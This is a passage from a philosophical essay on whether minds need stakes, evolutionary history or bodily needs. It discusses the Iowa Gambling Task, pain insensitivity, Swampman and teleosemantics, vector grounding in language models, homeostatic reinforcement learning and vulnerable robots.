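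The skin responses may also reflect uncertainty rather than a warning. In the original game, the bad decks have the most variable results as well as the worst. When another team made the good decks more variable, players clearly preferred the good decks but had stronger skin responses before choosing from them.

In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply that under the hypothesis, emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are conscious of the signals. The hypothesis therefore never depended on players' ignorance. Several patients eventually realised which decks were bad and still chose them. These patients also lacked the skin responses they should have had if such responses simply came from conscious knowledge.

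This reply is somewhat persuasive. Maia and McClelland's results show that healthy players know enough to play well but, as the two acknowledge, not that they play well because of this knowledge. The patients' results don't settle the question either, because the damage could have cut the connections from conscious knowledge to both choices and skin responses.

### Unlearning a good deck

Maia and McClelland also doubt that the patients were ignoring the future. Each card's win and loss come at the same time. On average, a card from deck B wins $100 and loses $125, so even a player who cared only about the next card would do better to avoid that deck.

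In the Iowa Gambling Task, patients with ventromedial damage may have had trouble abandoning a choice that had worked. In the card sequence printed in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, deck B pays $100 eight times before the ninth card costs $1,250. Players first learn that the deck is good and then have to unlearn it, which psychologists call reversal learning. Patients with ventromedial damage are bad at this even in much simpler tasks. In one, patients with damage in a similar area could report that the rewards had changed but still made the old choice.

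Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this explanation by changing only the order of the cards, so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. This is a serious problem for the somatic marker hypothesis, because reordering the cards should not have restored the patients' markers.

Bechara and colleagues answer that a person needs a signal to stop making an old choice, and that this signal is a somatic marker. Maia and McClelland (2005) respond that the ventromedial cortex also connects directly to the striatum, a deeper region that helps select actions, and that damage to the striatum also impairs reversal learning. The brain could therefore use an option's value to guide a choice without involving the body. They claim only that no evidence yet requires the somatic marker hypothesis, not that they have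 disproved it.

Another weakness of the task is that a preference for deck B, which has frequent wins and rare large losses, is not in itself a sign of brain damage. *Immediate gain is long-term loss* cites a growing number of studies in which healthy players keep preferring that deck.

### Choosing without feedback from the body

Pure autonomic failure is a disease that begins in middle age and damages the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating, so people who have it lack many of the bodily changes that normally accompany emotion. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback* (2004) reports that patients did as well as healthy people on the Iowa Gambling Task, and at recognising facial expressions and working out what other people think. They did worse only on a test of attributing emotions.

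Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that these patients' brains simulate the missing feedback through an "as if" loop. The patients had normal bodily responses until middle age, so their brains may have learned to do this, as the study suggests. But this explanation makes the hypothesis hard to test, because good decisions then fit it whether or not the body responds. A better test would use people who had lacked the feedback from birth. Dunn and colleagues also find little evidence that feedback from the body causes good play. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* goes further and calls the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in emotion "rather overwhelming".

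If good choices required signals from a living body, that would support the upkeep reading of the argument from stakes and strengthen the case for the vulnerable robots that Man and Damasio propose. If the brain needs only a learned value for each option, that value could come from something other than the body. A short computer program could play the game well by recording each deck's average result, usually choosing the best deck and occasionally trying the others.

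### People who have never felt pain

Pain looks harder to do without. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced a complete inability to feel pain in families from northern Pakistan to mutations in SCN9A, a gene for part of a channel that nerve cells use to send pain signals. Their research began with a boy of about ten who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died at around 14 after jumping off a roof.

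*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, a study of other mutations in this gene, describes three girls from one Bedouin family, aged 3, 5 and 15, whose intelligence was normal on examination. They could feel light touch and pinpricks, but a hard squeeze of the fingertips or the Achilles tendon did not bother them. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One had a broken shin that was found only because she was limping.

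*Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with the same kind of mutation. As a child she burned herself, broke bones, and injured her eyes and tongue, but she had no other notable medical history until she developed nerve pain after giving birth. She may have learned to avoid injury in other ways, such as by watching what she was doing, but one case isn't enough to establish this.

The risk of early death is harder to assess. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that accumulated injuries help shorten the lives of affected children. But doctors use the same name for several conditions. Mutations in another gene, NTRK1, cause a form in which people also cannot sweat and may have intellectual disabilities. Children who can't sweat can overheat dangerously, so their deaths are a poor measure of the danger of not feeling pain. Their intellectual disabilities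 don't show that thinking requires pain either, because NTRK1 affects how nerves respond to a growth factor, and mutations in it can cause other problems. The SCN9A cases are more informative because most senses other than pain and smell remain intact, but they are very rare, so it is difficult to say how much the mutation shortens life.

Pain normally makes a child pull a hand away before a burn becomes serious, and the injuries of children who cannot feel pain show how useful that is. These children still developed normal intelligence, although the evidence is a doctor's general judgement, which is much less precise than Elliot's test results.

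### The motives that remained

Whether Elliot kept his intelligence depends on how it is defined. His test performance remained excellent, but he became much worse at achieving goals, including ordinary ones such as keeping a job, so under Legg and Hutter's definition he lost a good deal of intelligence. This gives some support to the functional version of the argument from stakes, at least for humans, because people who lose part of their system for valuing outcomes can fail at tasks they otherwise seem equipped to do.

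Elliot also had 35 years of normal emotion in which to develop his abilities. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Like Elliot, they had normal basic cognitive abilities and severely impaired social behaviour, but unlike him they also reasoned poorly about social and moral questions. People may therefore need these emotional signals to learn some things that they can later remember without them, though two cases are limited evidence.

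Injuries like these show how human brains work, but they don't show that every intelligent system needs emotional signals. A brain that developed with these signals may depend on them in ways that a differently built system would not. The signals can also make human decisions worse. Bechara and colleagues note that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people in certain tasks.

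All of these people still preferred some things to others. The patients with frontal damage reacted to losses, went back to the decks with the larger wins, and cooperated with researchers over repeated sessions. People who can't feel pain still get hungry and thirsty. Someone with no preferences would have no reason to turn over a card or answer a question, so a score of zero on a test would not show whether that person could think.

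## Swampman and whether a mind needs an evolutionary past

Elliot and the children who could not feel pain lacked some of the evolved signals that other people have, but they still had ancestors. Every real animal has ancestors, so philosophers use an imaginary case to ask whether ancestry itself matters to having a mind.

In 1987, the American philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning breaks his body down into its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody notices a difference.

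Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman can't recognise Davidson's friends, because he has never met them. Davidson held that Swampman means nothing by the sound "house", because he didn't learn it among houses and people who talked about them. Nor could Davidson see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Davidson's argument is about Swampman's own missing past and does not mention natural selection. But Swampman lacks both a childhood and ancestors. To separate the two, suppose the lightning had made a baby and a local family had raised her. By forty she would have learned the word "house" in the usual way, so Davidson's reason for denying that Swampman has thoughts would not apply to her, even though she would still have no ancestors.

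Swampman became best known as a problem for philosophers who ground meaning in selection. His molecules are arranged exactly as Davidson's were, so he behaves exactly as Davidson would have, and if he has no mind, only his history can explain why.

### The frog, the fly and the pellet

These philosophers, who include Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander, hold a theory called teleosemantics. It is based on the idea of a proper function, which also underlies the ancestry account of what a bacterium's receptors are for. Millikan developed the idea in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its proper function, because only pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and reproduce. Something can have a proper function even if it almost always fails to perform it, as sperm cells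 almost always fail to fertilise an egg.

Teleosemantics uses functions to explain how a brain state can be about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a thought that blossoms are forming. A theory of content has to explain why the thought is about blossoms forming rather than flying pigs or nothing at all.

The standard simple case is a frog that snaps at passing flies. When a small dark thing moves across its view, its visual system enters a state that triggers the tongue. A pellet from an air gun triggers this state too. On this account, the state has the function of responding to flies, because earlier frogs with it left more offspring by catching flies, and pellets contributed nothing. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore misrepresented it. If the state were instead about whatever caused it, it would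 be about anything that is either a fly or a pellet, and the frog could never make a mistake.

The frog's evolutionary history doesn't fully settle what the state represents. Bergman lists a fly, food, and a small, dark, moving object as plausible candidates. In the ponds where frogs evolved, the same objects usually fitted all three descriptions. Millikan prefers food, because getting food is what made the state useful. Neander prefers the small, dark, moving object, because that is what a frog's eyes can pick out. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly but gets no food from it.

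Papineau applied the theory to human beliefs and desires. Roughly, a desire for milk has the function of getting the person milk, and a belief is about the circumstances in which acting on it would satisfy the person's desires.

### Why Swampman starts with no beliefs

Suppose that Swampman gets home from the swamp and goes to the fridge for milk. Davidson would have done this because he wanted milk and believed there was some in the fridge. In Swampman's case, teleosemantics leads to a different conclusion:

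1. A belief has to be about something, and it has to be possible for it to be false, as this one would be if the fridge were empty.
2. A brain state is about something only if it has a suitable function.
3. It has a function only if selection, or some similar process, preserved states of that kind because of what they did in the past.
4. Swampman's brain states exist because lightning happened to arrange some molecules, and nothing they do has ever affected whether they exist.
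5. So his brain states have no functions, are not about anything, and are not beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to his desire for milk. His heart doesn't have the function of pumping blood either, though it pumps just as well as Davidson's did.

Many people find this hard to believe. *What really lives in the swamp* describes the objection that such a creature would obviously see, plan and wonder. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of philosophers sympathetic to scientific accounts of the mind. Swampman was the most important reason they gave for not adopting teleosemantics.

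### Accepting the result, or avoiding it

Millikan's *On Swampkinds* compares Davidson's story with one she had told before him, in her 1984 book, in which molecules come together by cosmic accident to form a person's exact double. She thought the double might be conscious in just the way that person is, but would have no beliefs, hopes or intentions.

Another philosopher, Fred Dretske, tried to make this conclusion less strange by imagining an accidental copy of his car. The pointer on the copy's fuel gauge doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. In an ordinary car the gauge would be broken, but nobody designed the copy, so its pointer isn't supposed to do anything. The example shows well why standards of correctness might need a history. It is less convincing if the accidental gauge does follow the fuel level, because a driver could then rely on it as much as on any other gauge.

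Teleosemanticists can also dismiss the case as irrelevant. Papineau compares his theory to the discovery that water is H₂O. We can imagine a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, and this doesn't refute the chemistry. Likewise, a theory of what beliefs are in real creatures doesn't have to fit every creature we can imagine. Millikan adds that scientists group things into kinds so that they can learn about some members by studying others. This works for humans because they resemble each other partly because of common descent, whereas Swampman resembles them by luck. Neander points out that biologists classify cows by descent, so an accidental copy of a cow would not be a cow.

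This reply is reasonable, but evolution itself produces a mild version of the problem. Suppose a mutation gives one bird slightly sharper colour vision, which helps it find more ripe fruit. Selection has not yet favoured the new sensitivity, so on a strict reading it has no function in that bird. Yet it already does everything that will later cause it to spread. A teleosemanticist can rightly answer that the rest of the bird's visual system is old and has many functions, which makes the bird very different from Swampman. Still, a trait has to be useful before selection can favour it, so its usefulness can't depend on past selection.

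Other philosophers change the theory. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* keeps the requirement that a structure's effects help explain its presence, but applies it to the structure's *continued* presence. Lightning created the structure in Swampman's brain that sends him to the fridge. But that structure soon keeps him fed, and being fed keeps his brain working. After a while, the structure is still there partly because of what it does. This would give Swampman beliefs without an evolutionary past, though it is hard to say when he would have his first belief.

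### Functions from self-maintenance

On another account, Swampman's organs would have functions right away. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) bases functions on how a living system is organised now. Roughly, a part has a function if it helps maintain the system, the system produces or maintains it, and the system contains different parts that contribute in different ways. A heart keeps the body supplied with oxygen, the body keeps the heart alive, and the lungs and kidneys do other jobs. The third condition rules out a candle flame, which keeps itself burning by melting more wax but has no distinct parts with jobs of their own.

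Swampman's heart meets these conditions as soon as it beats. The account is close to autopoiesis, but it assigns functions to particular parts and provides a standard for failure. If Swampman's heart pumps too little blood, it is failing to do something that both he and the heart depend on.

Reproduction is a difficulty for this account, because a man's sperm cells do nothing to keep him alive. Defenders reply that a self-maintaining system can extend across generations, with parents and offspring as stages of it. That may be the best answer, but it makes functions depend partly on history again. Critics also argue that the account's conditions are so easy to meet that some simple non-living systems would have functions too.

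A state can also have a function without being a thought. Plausibly, Swampman's thirst has the function of getting him to drink, and so he wants water from the start. But when he sees one of Davidson's friends and says "Anna!", nothing about how his body maintains itself connects him with Anna in particular. If lightning had struck in a world where Anna never existed, his brain could have been exactly the same. So Davidson may have been right that Swampman doesn't recognise anyone, even if he was wrong that Swampman has no thoughts.

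### Functions from learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that an individual can acquire functions during its own life. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only while a tone is sounding. Some state of its brain occurs whenever it hears the tone, but at first this state doesn't affect whether it presses the lever. As the rat learns, the state begins to cause pressing, and it does so *because* it occurs when the tone sounds. In Dretske's view, the state now has the function of indicating the tone. If a similar noise sets it off and the rat presses for nothing, the rat has made a mistake.

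Dretske thought that beliefs needed this kind of history and that ancestry could not replace it. If an animal inherits a reflex, what the triggering state indicates explains why its ancestors survived, but not why this animal makes the movement. The animal would make it even if the reflex had never done it any good. In the rat, by contrast, what the state indicates explains how the rat's own brain came to be wired.

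On Dretske's account, Swampman has no beliefs when he leaves the swamp, because he has not learned anything yet. But he can start learning at once. His brain has the same structure as Davidson's, so food will strengthen his habits just as it would have strengthened Davidson's. If he learns the way to a new café, the states that guide him there have a history of their own. The account therefore requires a past of hours or weeks, rather than the millions of years of evolution behind a frog's eye.

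### Whether training can confer functions

A language model also changes as a result of its successes and failures. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that this can be enough for some of its internal states to be about the world. The title adapts the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition would lead only to more symbols. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of dictionary entries, but it too seems to have nothing that connects words to things.

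The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) takes two conditions from teleosemantics. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that text can satisfy the first condition. People who interacted with the world wrote the text, so its patterns carry information about the world. This connection to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because others have told them about it.

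The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's initial training only rewards it for predicting the next piece of text. Its success depends on what people wrote, whether or not it was true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers to each question by standards that include truthfulness. A second network learns to predict these rankings, and training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. An internal state that helps the model give true answers tends to survive this process because of the information it carries. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state has acquired a function that depends on how the world is, and that it misrepresents the world when it contributes to a false answer.

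They are more tentative about two other sources of functions. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. A network that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board, and these states affect its predictions. In the 2023 paper, they also suggest that a few examples in a prompt can give a model a function, such as matching colour names to the numbers computers use for them. The function would last only while the model was working on that prompt.

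Coelho Mollo and Millière think a body and senses would not be enough. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect the word "apple" with sights, sounds and movements. But like a model trained only to predict text, it would be learning to continue a record that other creatures made. Their criterion is whether training keeps a state because of the information it gives the system about the world.

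### What the raters select for

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* accepts the teleosemantic test but argues that current language models have trouble passing it. According to the paper, states from the initial training represent which words occur together, and human feedback redirects them towards what people *believe*. Suppose every rater wrongly thinks a certain river is the longest in the world. Training will then favour the false answer. The model's states may therefore have the function of tracking human opinion, which usually but not always matches the facts.

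The same problem arose with the frog, whose visual state has a history that fits flies, food and small dark objects equally well. The history of the model's states may likewise fit both facts and opinions about facts. The objection is strong for training that relies on human ratings. It is weaker when the reward depends on what actually happens, such as whether a program runs correctly. Nobody's opinion of the program then affects the reward, although people still chose the test. Coelho Mollo and Millière also point to recent models that control robots, in which training can preserve a state because it helps the robot move objects successfully.

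Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, raises a different objection, that the model gets its connection with the world second-hand from its raters. A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, so the animal that represents the fly is also the one that selection acts on. With a language model, the raters are the ones who deal with fires and rivers, and the model only has to produce text that satisfies them. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because there is no air to breathe there. The model goes on recommending a walk outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

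The Mars example shows that the model isn't in touch with its present surroundings, but it doesn't show that the model's states lack content. A frog in a laboratory goes on snapping at pellets, and teleosemanticists count this as a mistake about something. The first half of Cojocariu's objection is harder to answer. The model has nothing to lose by being wrong, and someone else's needs and knowledge determine what counts as success. Whether this matters to content depends on whether selection has to work through benefits to the system itself. In their blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the relevant history as one in which carrying information helped the system to persist or reproduce. That fits the frog, but for fine-tuning their argument shows only that certain internal states persist, which is a weaker condition.

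In *Vector Grounding?* (Skywritings, 2023), Harnad himself replies that at least some words need a direct connection with things. He cites research on dictionaries which found that someone who knew about 1,000 words could learn all the others from definitions. Learning those first words requires an ability to recognise and handle the things they refer to, which a text-only model lacks. Harnad's requirement concerns what a system can do, so Swampman meets it on his first day, when he can already pick out an apple and eat it.

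A reader commenting on the blog post asks how this differs from an engineer adjusting a simple controller, such as one that keeps a machine at a steady speed, until it works well. The controller's internal states also survive because they guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents speed in a very limited way, because they claim little for representation and do not say that language models understand anything or have minds. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding.

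### Which versions of the argument need a past

The accounts give different results because they require different things, and no two of the cases below have the same combination of them.

| | Ancestors shaped by selection | Own history of learning or training | Maintains itself now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn animal | Yes | Hardly any | Yes |
| Swampman on arrival | No | No | Yes |
| Swampman a year later | No | Yes | Yes |
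| Trained language model | No | Yes | No |

Only the ancestry reading of the argument from stakes requires an evolutionary past. Lee's definition of intelligence is harder to classify, because it mentions self-replication, and Swampman could presumably have children. Anyone who says that a system is intelligent only if it descends from creatures that struggled to survive must deny that Swampman is intelligent, even though he can solve every problem Davidson could have solved. This position is consistent, but it implies that nobody could tell whether a system is intelligent by observing its behavior or examining its body.

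The functional version of the argument, that a system without stakes will fail at some tasks, can't depend on ancestry. Swampman and Davidson would get the same score on every test because their brains and bodies are the same. Ancestry can help explain how a brain came to have a useful structure, but it makes no further difference to what that structure can do. If language models fail at something that animals do well, the cause has to be a difference in how they work now. Swampman also does little to challenge the historical version, that evolved stakes were the only route to intelligence, because a freak accident in a story is not a route that anyone could follow.

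The upkeep reading depends only on a system's present organization, so Swampman satisfies it as soon as he exists. A language model doesn't, because engineers and power stations keep it running and its answers do nothing to repair or preserve it.

If a mind must have functions acquired through learning, a trained machine could meet that requirement. If Dretske is right that learning can make a state be about something, the remaining question is whether the machine's training selects for the right thing, and if it doesn't, better training could fix that. The machine would still have nothing at stake, because being wrong would do it no harm.

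## Simulated creatures and robots that are given needs

Some researchers have tried to build artificial systems with something like needs, such as simulated creatures that get hungry or robots with fragile bodies. The researchers can add one feature at a time and see what it contributes, which is very hard to do with an animal.

### Creatures that inherit their values

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether creatures could learn if natural selection were their only source of feedback. Selection is poor feedback for an individual because it doesn't indicate which of the creature's many actions was fatal, and the creature can't learn once it is dead.

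Their simulated creatures therefore inherit a network that rates situations as better or worse, and learn from its ratings during their lives. Nobody checks whether the ratings are right, but creatures with misleading ratings are less likely to survive and reproduce, so useful ratings spread. In the terms of the review *Learning and evolution*, evolution turns sensory input into a reinforcement signal that the creature generates for itself.

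Ackley and Littman compared evolution alone, learning alone and the two together, and the combination was the most successful at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation. They then ran one well-adapted population far beyond the original time limit. The combination's success supports the division of labour in Robson's model, in which an animal inherits a way of scoring outcomes and learns the rest. It doesn't show that mortality made the creatures better learners, because populations could die out whether or not their members learned.

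### Why a hungry agent needs a reward for water

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied what an agent should find rewarding. Their simulated agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations stay fixed during an agent's life but differ between lives. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one time step, and every step without hunger adds one point to its fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

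The agent learns from a reward function, which gives each state a numerical score. This score need not match the agent's fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving one number to each combination of hunger and thirst. They measured agents' average fitness with each function over lives of 75,000 steps.

The agent's fitness depended only on not being hungry, but many reward functions did better than rewarding that alone. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, and at least 0.5 when it had just eaten. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less for each step it was also thirsty. All the functions that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst.

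The likely reason is how the agent learns. For each action in each situation, it keeps an estimate of the reward that will follow. After acting, it moves this estimate towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of its best next action. The value of food therefore spreads backwards through the agent's estimates one step at a time, and reaches the water in another corner slowly. With a thirst penalty, drinking raises the agent's reward immediately. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps on average, which avoids about 0.4 in penalties, a little less than the reward for one meal. When the researchers made the absence of thirst much more rewarding, agents kept themselves from getting thirsty but didn't eat often enough.

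So a reward for something that doesn't directly count towards fitness can increase fitness. But thirst doesn't endanger the agent, which lives for 75,000 steps even if it never drinks. The researchers also found the best reward function by testing every candidate, without any agents competing to survive. An engineer could therefore give a system the same advantage without giving it anything to lose.

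### When curiosity does better than hunger

In another task in the 2009 paper, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function still favoured opening them, by making the penalty for hunger smaller while a box was half open. Agents with this function practised on empty boxes and could collect food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

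*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a 2010 follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows a much larger effect. The agent moves among three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at the end. The agent can't see the worm until it reaches that spot, and when it eats the worm, another appears in one of the other two corridors. The agent plans ahead using a model of its surroundings that predicts what comes next from the current observation alone, which isn't enough information.

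| What the agent gets a reward for | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and actions it has not taken recently | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model wrongly predicted food in places where it had found food before. The best reward function gave far more weight to actions the agent hadn't taken recently than to eating, which kept the agent searching all the corridors.

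Singh and colleagues conclude that an important function of such rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or an inability to see where the food is. They note that a reward for fitness alone would eventually lead to the best behaviour in the box task, given enough time, a suitable learning method and an unchanging world. Every real learner has limitations, so there is still good reason to build in rewards for drinking or exploring. But the extra reward that helped most in the worm task was for novelty, which isn't a bodily need.

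### Reward as a return to balance

In these experiments, the researchers searched through many possible reward functions for the one that led to the most fitness. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead calculate the reward from the state of a simulated body. The body has several vital quantities, such as its temperature and blood sugar, and each has a set point, or ideal level. The agent's drive is a measure of how far these quantities are from their set points:

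D = (|d₁|ⁿ + |d₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where each *d* is the distance of one quantity from its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

If *n* is 4, *m* is 2 and only one quantity is off its set point, the drive is the square of the deficit. An animal that is 40 units short of food has a drive of 1,600. If it eats 10 units, its drive falls to 900, so it gets a reward of 700. For an animal that is 10 units short, the same meal reduces the drive from 100 to 0, so the reward is 100. If that animal then eats another 10 units, it overshoots its set point and gets a reward of −100.

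Other needs also affect what the meal is worth. If the animal that is 10 units short of food is also 40 units short of water, its drive is √(10⁴ + 40⁴), or about 1,603. Eating lowers the drive only to 1,600, so the meal is worth about 3 instead of 100. Keramati and Gutkin point to experiments in which one need suppresses interest in satisfying another, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

The same formula makes the agent avoid risk. If it can have either 10 units of food for certain or an even chance of 0 or 20, it chooses the certain 10.

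| Deficit | Reward for a certain 10 units | Average reward for 0 or 20 units |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 700 | 600 |
| 20 | 300 | 200 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

At a deficit of 40, for example, the gamble is worth either 0 or 1,200, an average of 600. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, so the chance of a large meal doesn't make up for the chance of none. With a squared deficit, the gamble is always worth 100 less, which is the variance of the two amounts. Other values that Keramati and Gutkin allow for *n* and *m* change the size of this difference, but the agent never prefers the gamble.

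Keramati and Gutkin's agent always avoids risk, which is a problem if the model is meant to describe a starving animal. In Stephens's model such an animal should gamble, and juncos in the cold tended to do so. Keramati and Gutkin's agent doesn't, because its drive rises smoothly with its need and the model has no level of need at which it dies.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that if an agent values earlier rewards more than later ones, the behaviour that collects the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points over time. Without that preference, the agent would have no reason to hurry, because removing a deficit of 40 gives a total reward of 1,600 whether it happens today or tomorrow. If each day's delay reduces a reward's value by 10 per cent, waiting until tomorrow lowers the value to 1,440.

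A system that learns from this kind of reward can also act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment with ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, animals received an ethanol injection after a distinctive cue, and the drop in their temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the cue came without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent likewise learns to warm itself when it detects the cue, because this keeps its temperature closer to the set point after the injection.

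Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and other sensations in the mouth to estimate how far food or water will reduce their need. Their model doesn't assume that animals sense the benefit directly. In another experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths but not one that put the same amount straight into their stomachs. Saccharin is rewarding because animals wrongly estimate that it will reduce their need. So even in this model, the animal learns from a stand-in for its need, much as the sodium-starved rats acted on internal signals.

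The simulated agents learned to avoid extreme states without the threat of death. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from their set point and moved one unit up or down at a time. None got more than 61 units away in 1,500 steps. An untrained agent has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking all of its first ten steps away from the set point, and each step away brings a penalty that makes the agent less likely to repeat it.

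Keramati and Gutkin designed the model to explain how animals behave, not to beat other learning programs. Later work such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* has a similar purpose.

### Robots that adapt to reversed vision

In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), the enactivist Ezequiel Di Paolo simulated robots that moved towards a series of lights. Each robot had a small artificial brain. When a brain cell's activity went outside certain limits, its connections began to change. Di Paolo evolved the robots both to approach lights and to maintain internal balance by keeping their cells' activity within these limits.

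He then swapped left and right in the robots' vision. At first they could no longer reach the lights, and in most cases their cells went outside their limits, which set off changes in the connections. After failing for a long time, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes in the strength of their sensors and motors.

The robots' own instability triggered the relearning, without any input telling them that their vision was reversed or any score for reaching lights after the reversal. This probably worked because evolution had favoured robots that were stable *while* approaching lights. A robot whose cells happened to stay within their limits after the reversal would have had no signal to change, however badly it was doing.

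Di Paolo calls his results promising but preliminary. They support the idea that an internal measure of balance can help a system cope with a change its designer didn't prepare it for. But the robots regulated the activity of their artificial neurons, not a supply of energy, so they didn't starve if they failed to reach a light.

### Bodies that can be damaged

In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed making robots vulnerable so that they have something to lose, whereas engineers usually protect robots by making them tougher. They suggested soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could register contact, strain and damage across its body. A learning system would connect these internal signals with what the robot sees and hears, and the robot would come to treat events as good or bad according to their effects on its body. This resembles the role that Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis gives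 to bodily signals in human choices.

Damasio also co-wrote a more general proposal, *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). It sets out two conditions for an agent to be embodied in the way animals are. The agent must be part of its environment, so that events can change its senses, its limbs and how it makes decisions. It must also tend to drift towards a state in which it can never act again, so that it has to work to prevent this. The second condition is close to precariousness, though the paper takes its terms for both from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

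Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that such an agent will tend to seek empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect what happens next. In a simple case, we can calculate empowerment in bits from the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent in the middle of an open grid can reach four neighbouring squares, so it has 2 bits. In a corner, two of its four moves leave it where it is, so it has three possible results, or about 1.6 bits. A dead agent can't affect anything, so it has 0 bits. An agent that keeps its empowerment high therefore avoids death and keeps options open for needs it can't yet predict.

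They also think that vulnerability makes an agent more adaptable. A young child is easily affected by its surroundings, which exposes it to harm but also lets it learn. In their view, a system that is open to useful change must also be open to change for the worse. That is plausible, but change for the worse doesn't have to be permanent, because a program can alter itself extensively and go back to a saved copy if the result is bad.

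Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument about care is more speculative. An agent that understands its own vulnerability might use that understanding to model others, and might help them because it depends on them. But as they acknowledge, an agent can also increase its empowerment by forcing others to serve it. Many vulnerable animals eat each other, so shared vulnerability can't be enough to produce care.

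The paper proposes a research programme and reports no experiments, but its suggestions are concrete enough to test. For example, a simulated agent's eyesight could get worse as its energy runs down, its joints could wear out, or damage could erase parts of its memory.

### Motives and mortal hardware

Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that even a well-designed need can't produce real motivation if an ordinary digital computer calculates it. He thinks real motivation requires mortal computation, a term the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced for computation that can't be separated from the hardware doing it. A digital program can move to another machine when its computer breaks, but what a brain has learned depends on its own cells and connections and is lost when the brain dies.

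Kiefer sees a desire as a state that starts movement from within. In a living body, random fluctuations in small parts, such as nerve cells, contribute to what the whole animal does. The body's structure limits these fluctuations but doesn't cancel them out. Kiefer describes life as maximising entropy under constraints, which roughly means an organism tends to vary as much as its structure allows. He thinks curiosity and the ability to change one's own goals come from this tendency.

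A digital computer, by contrast, works by making such fluctuations irrelevant. The voltage in a transistor is never steady, but the machine treats it as either 0 or 1, and a fluctuation large enough to change that value would cause an error. Kiefer compares software to a sign made of burning letters. The fire has nothing to do with the sign's meaning, and anything else that glows would work as well. He concludes that a simulated agent has no motives of its own, even if its code rewards it for staying near a set point.

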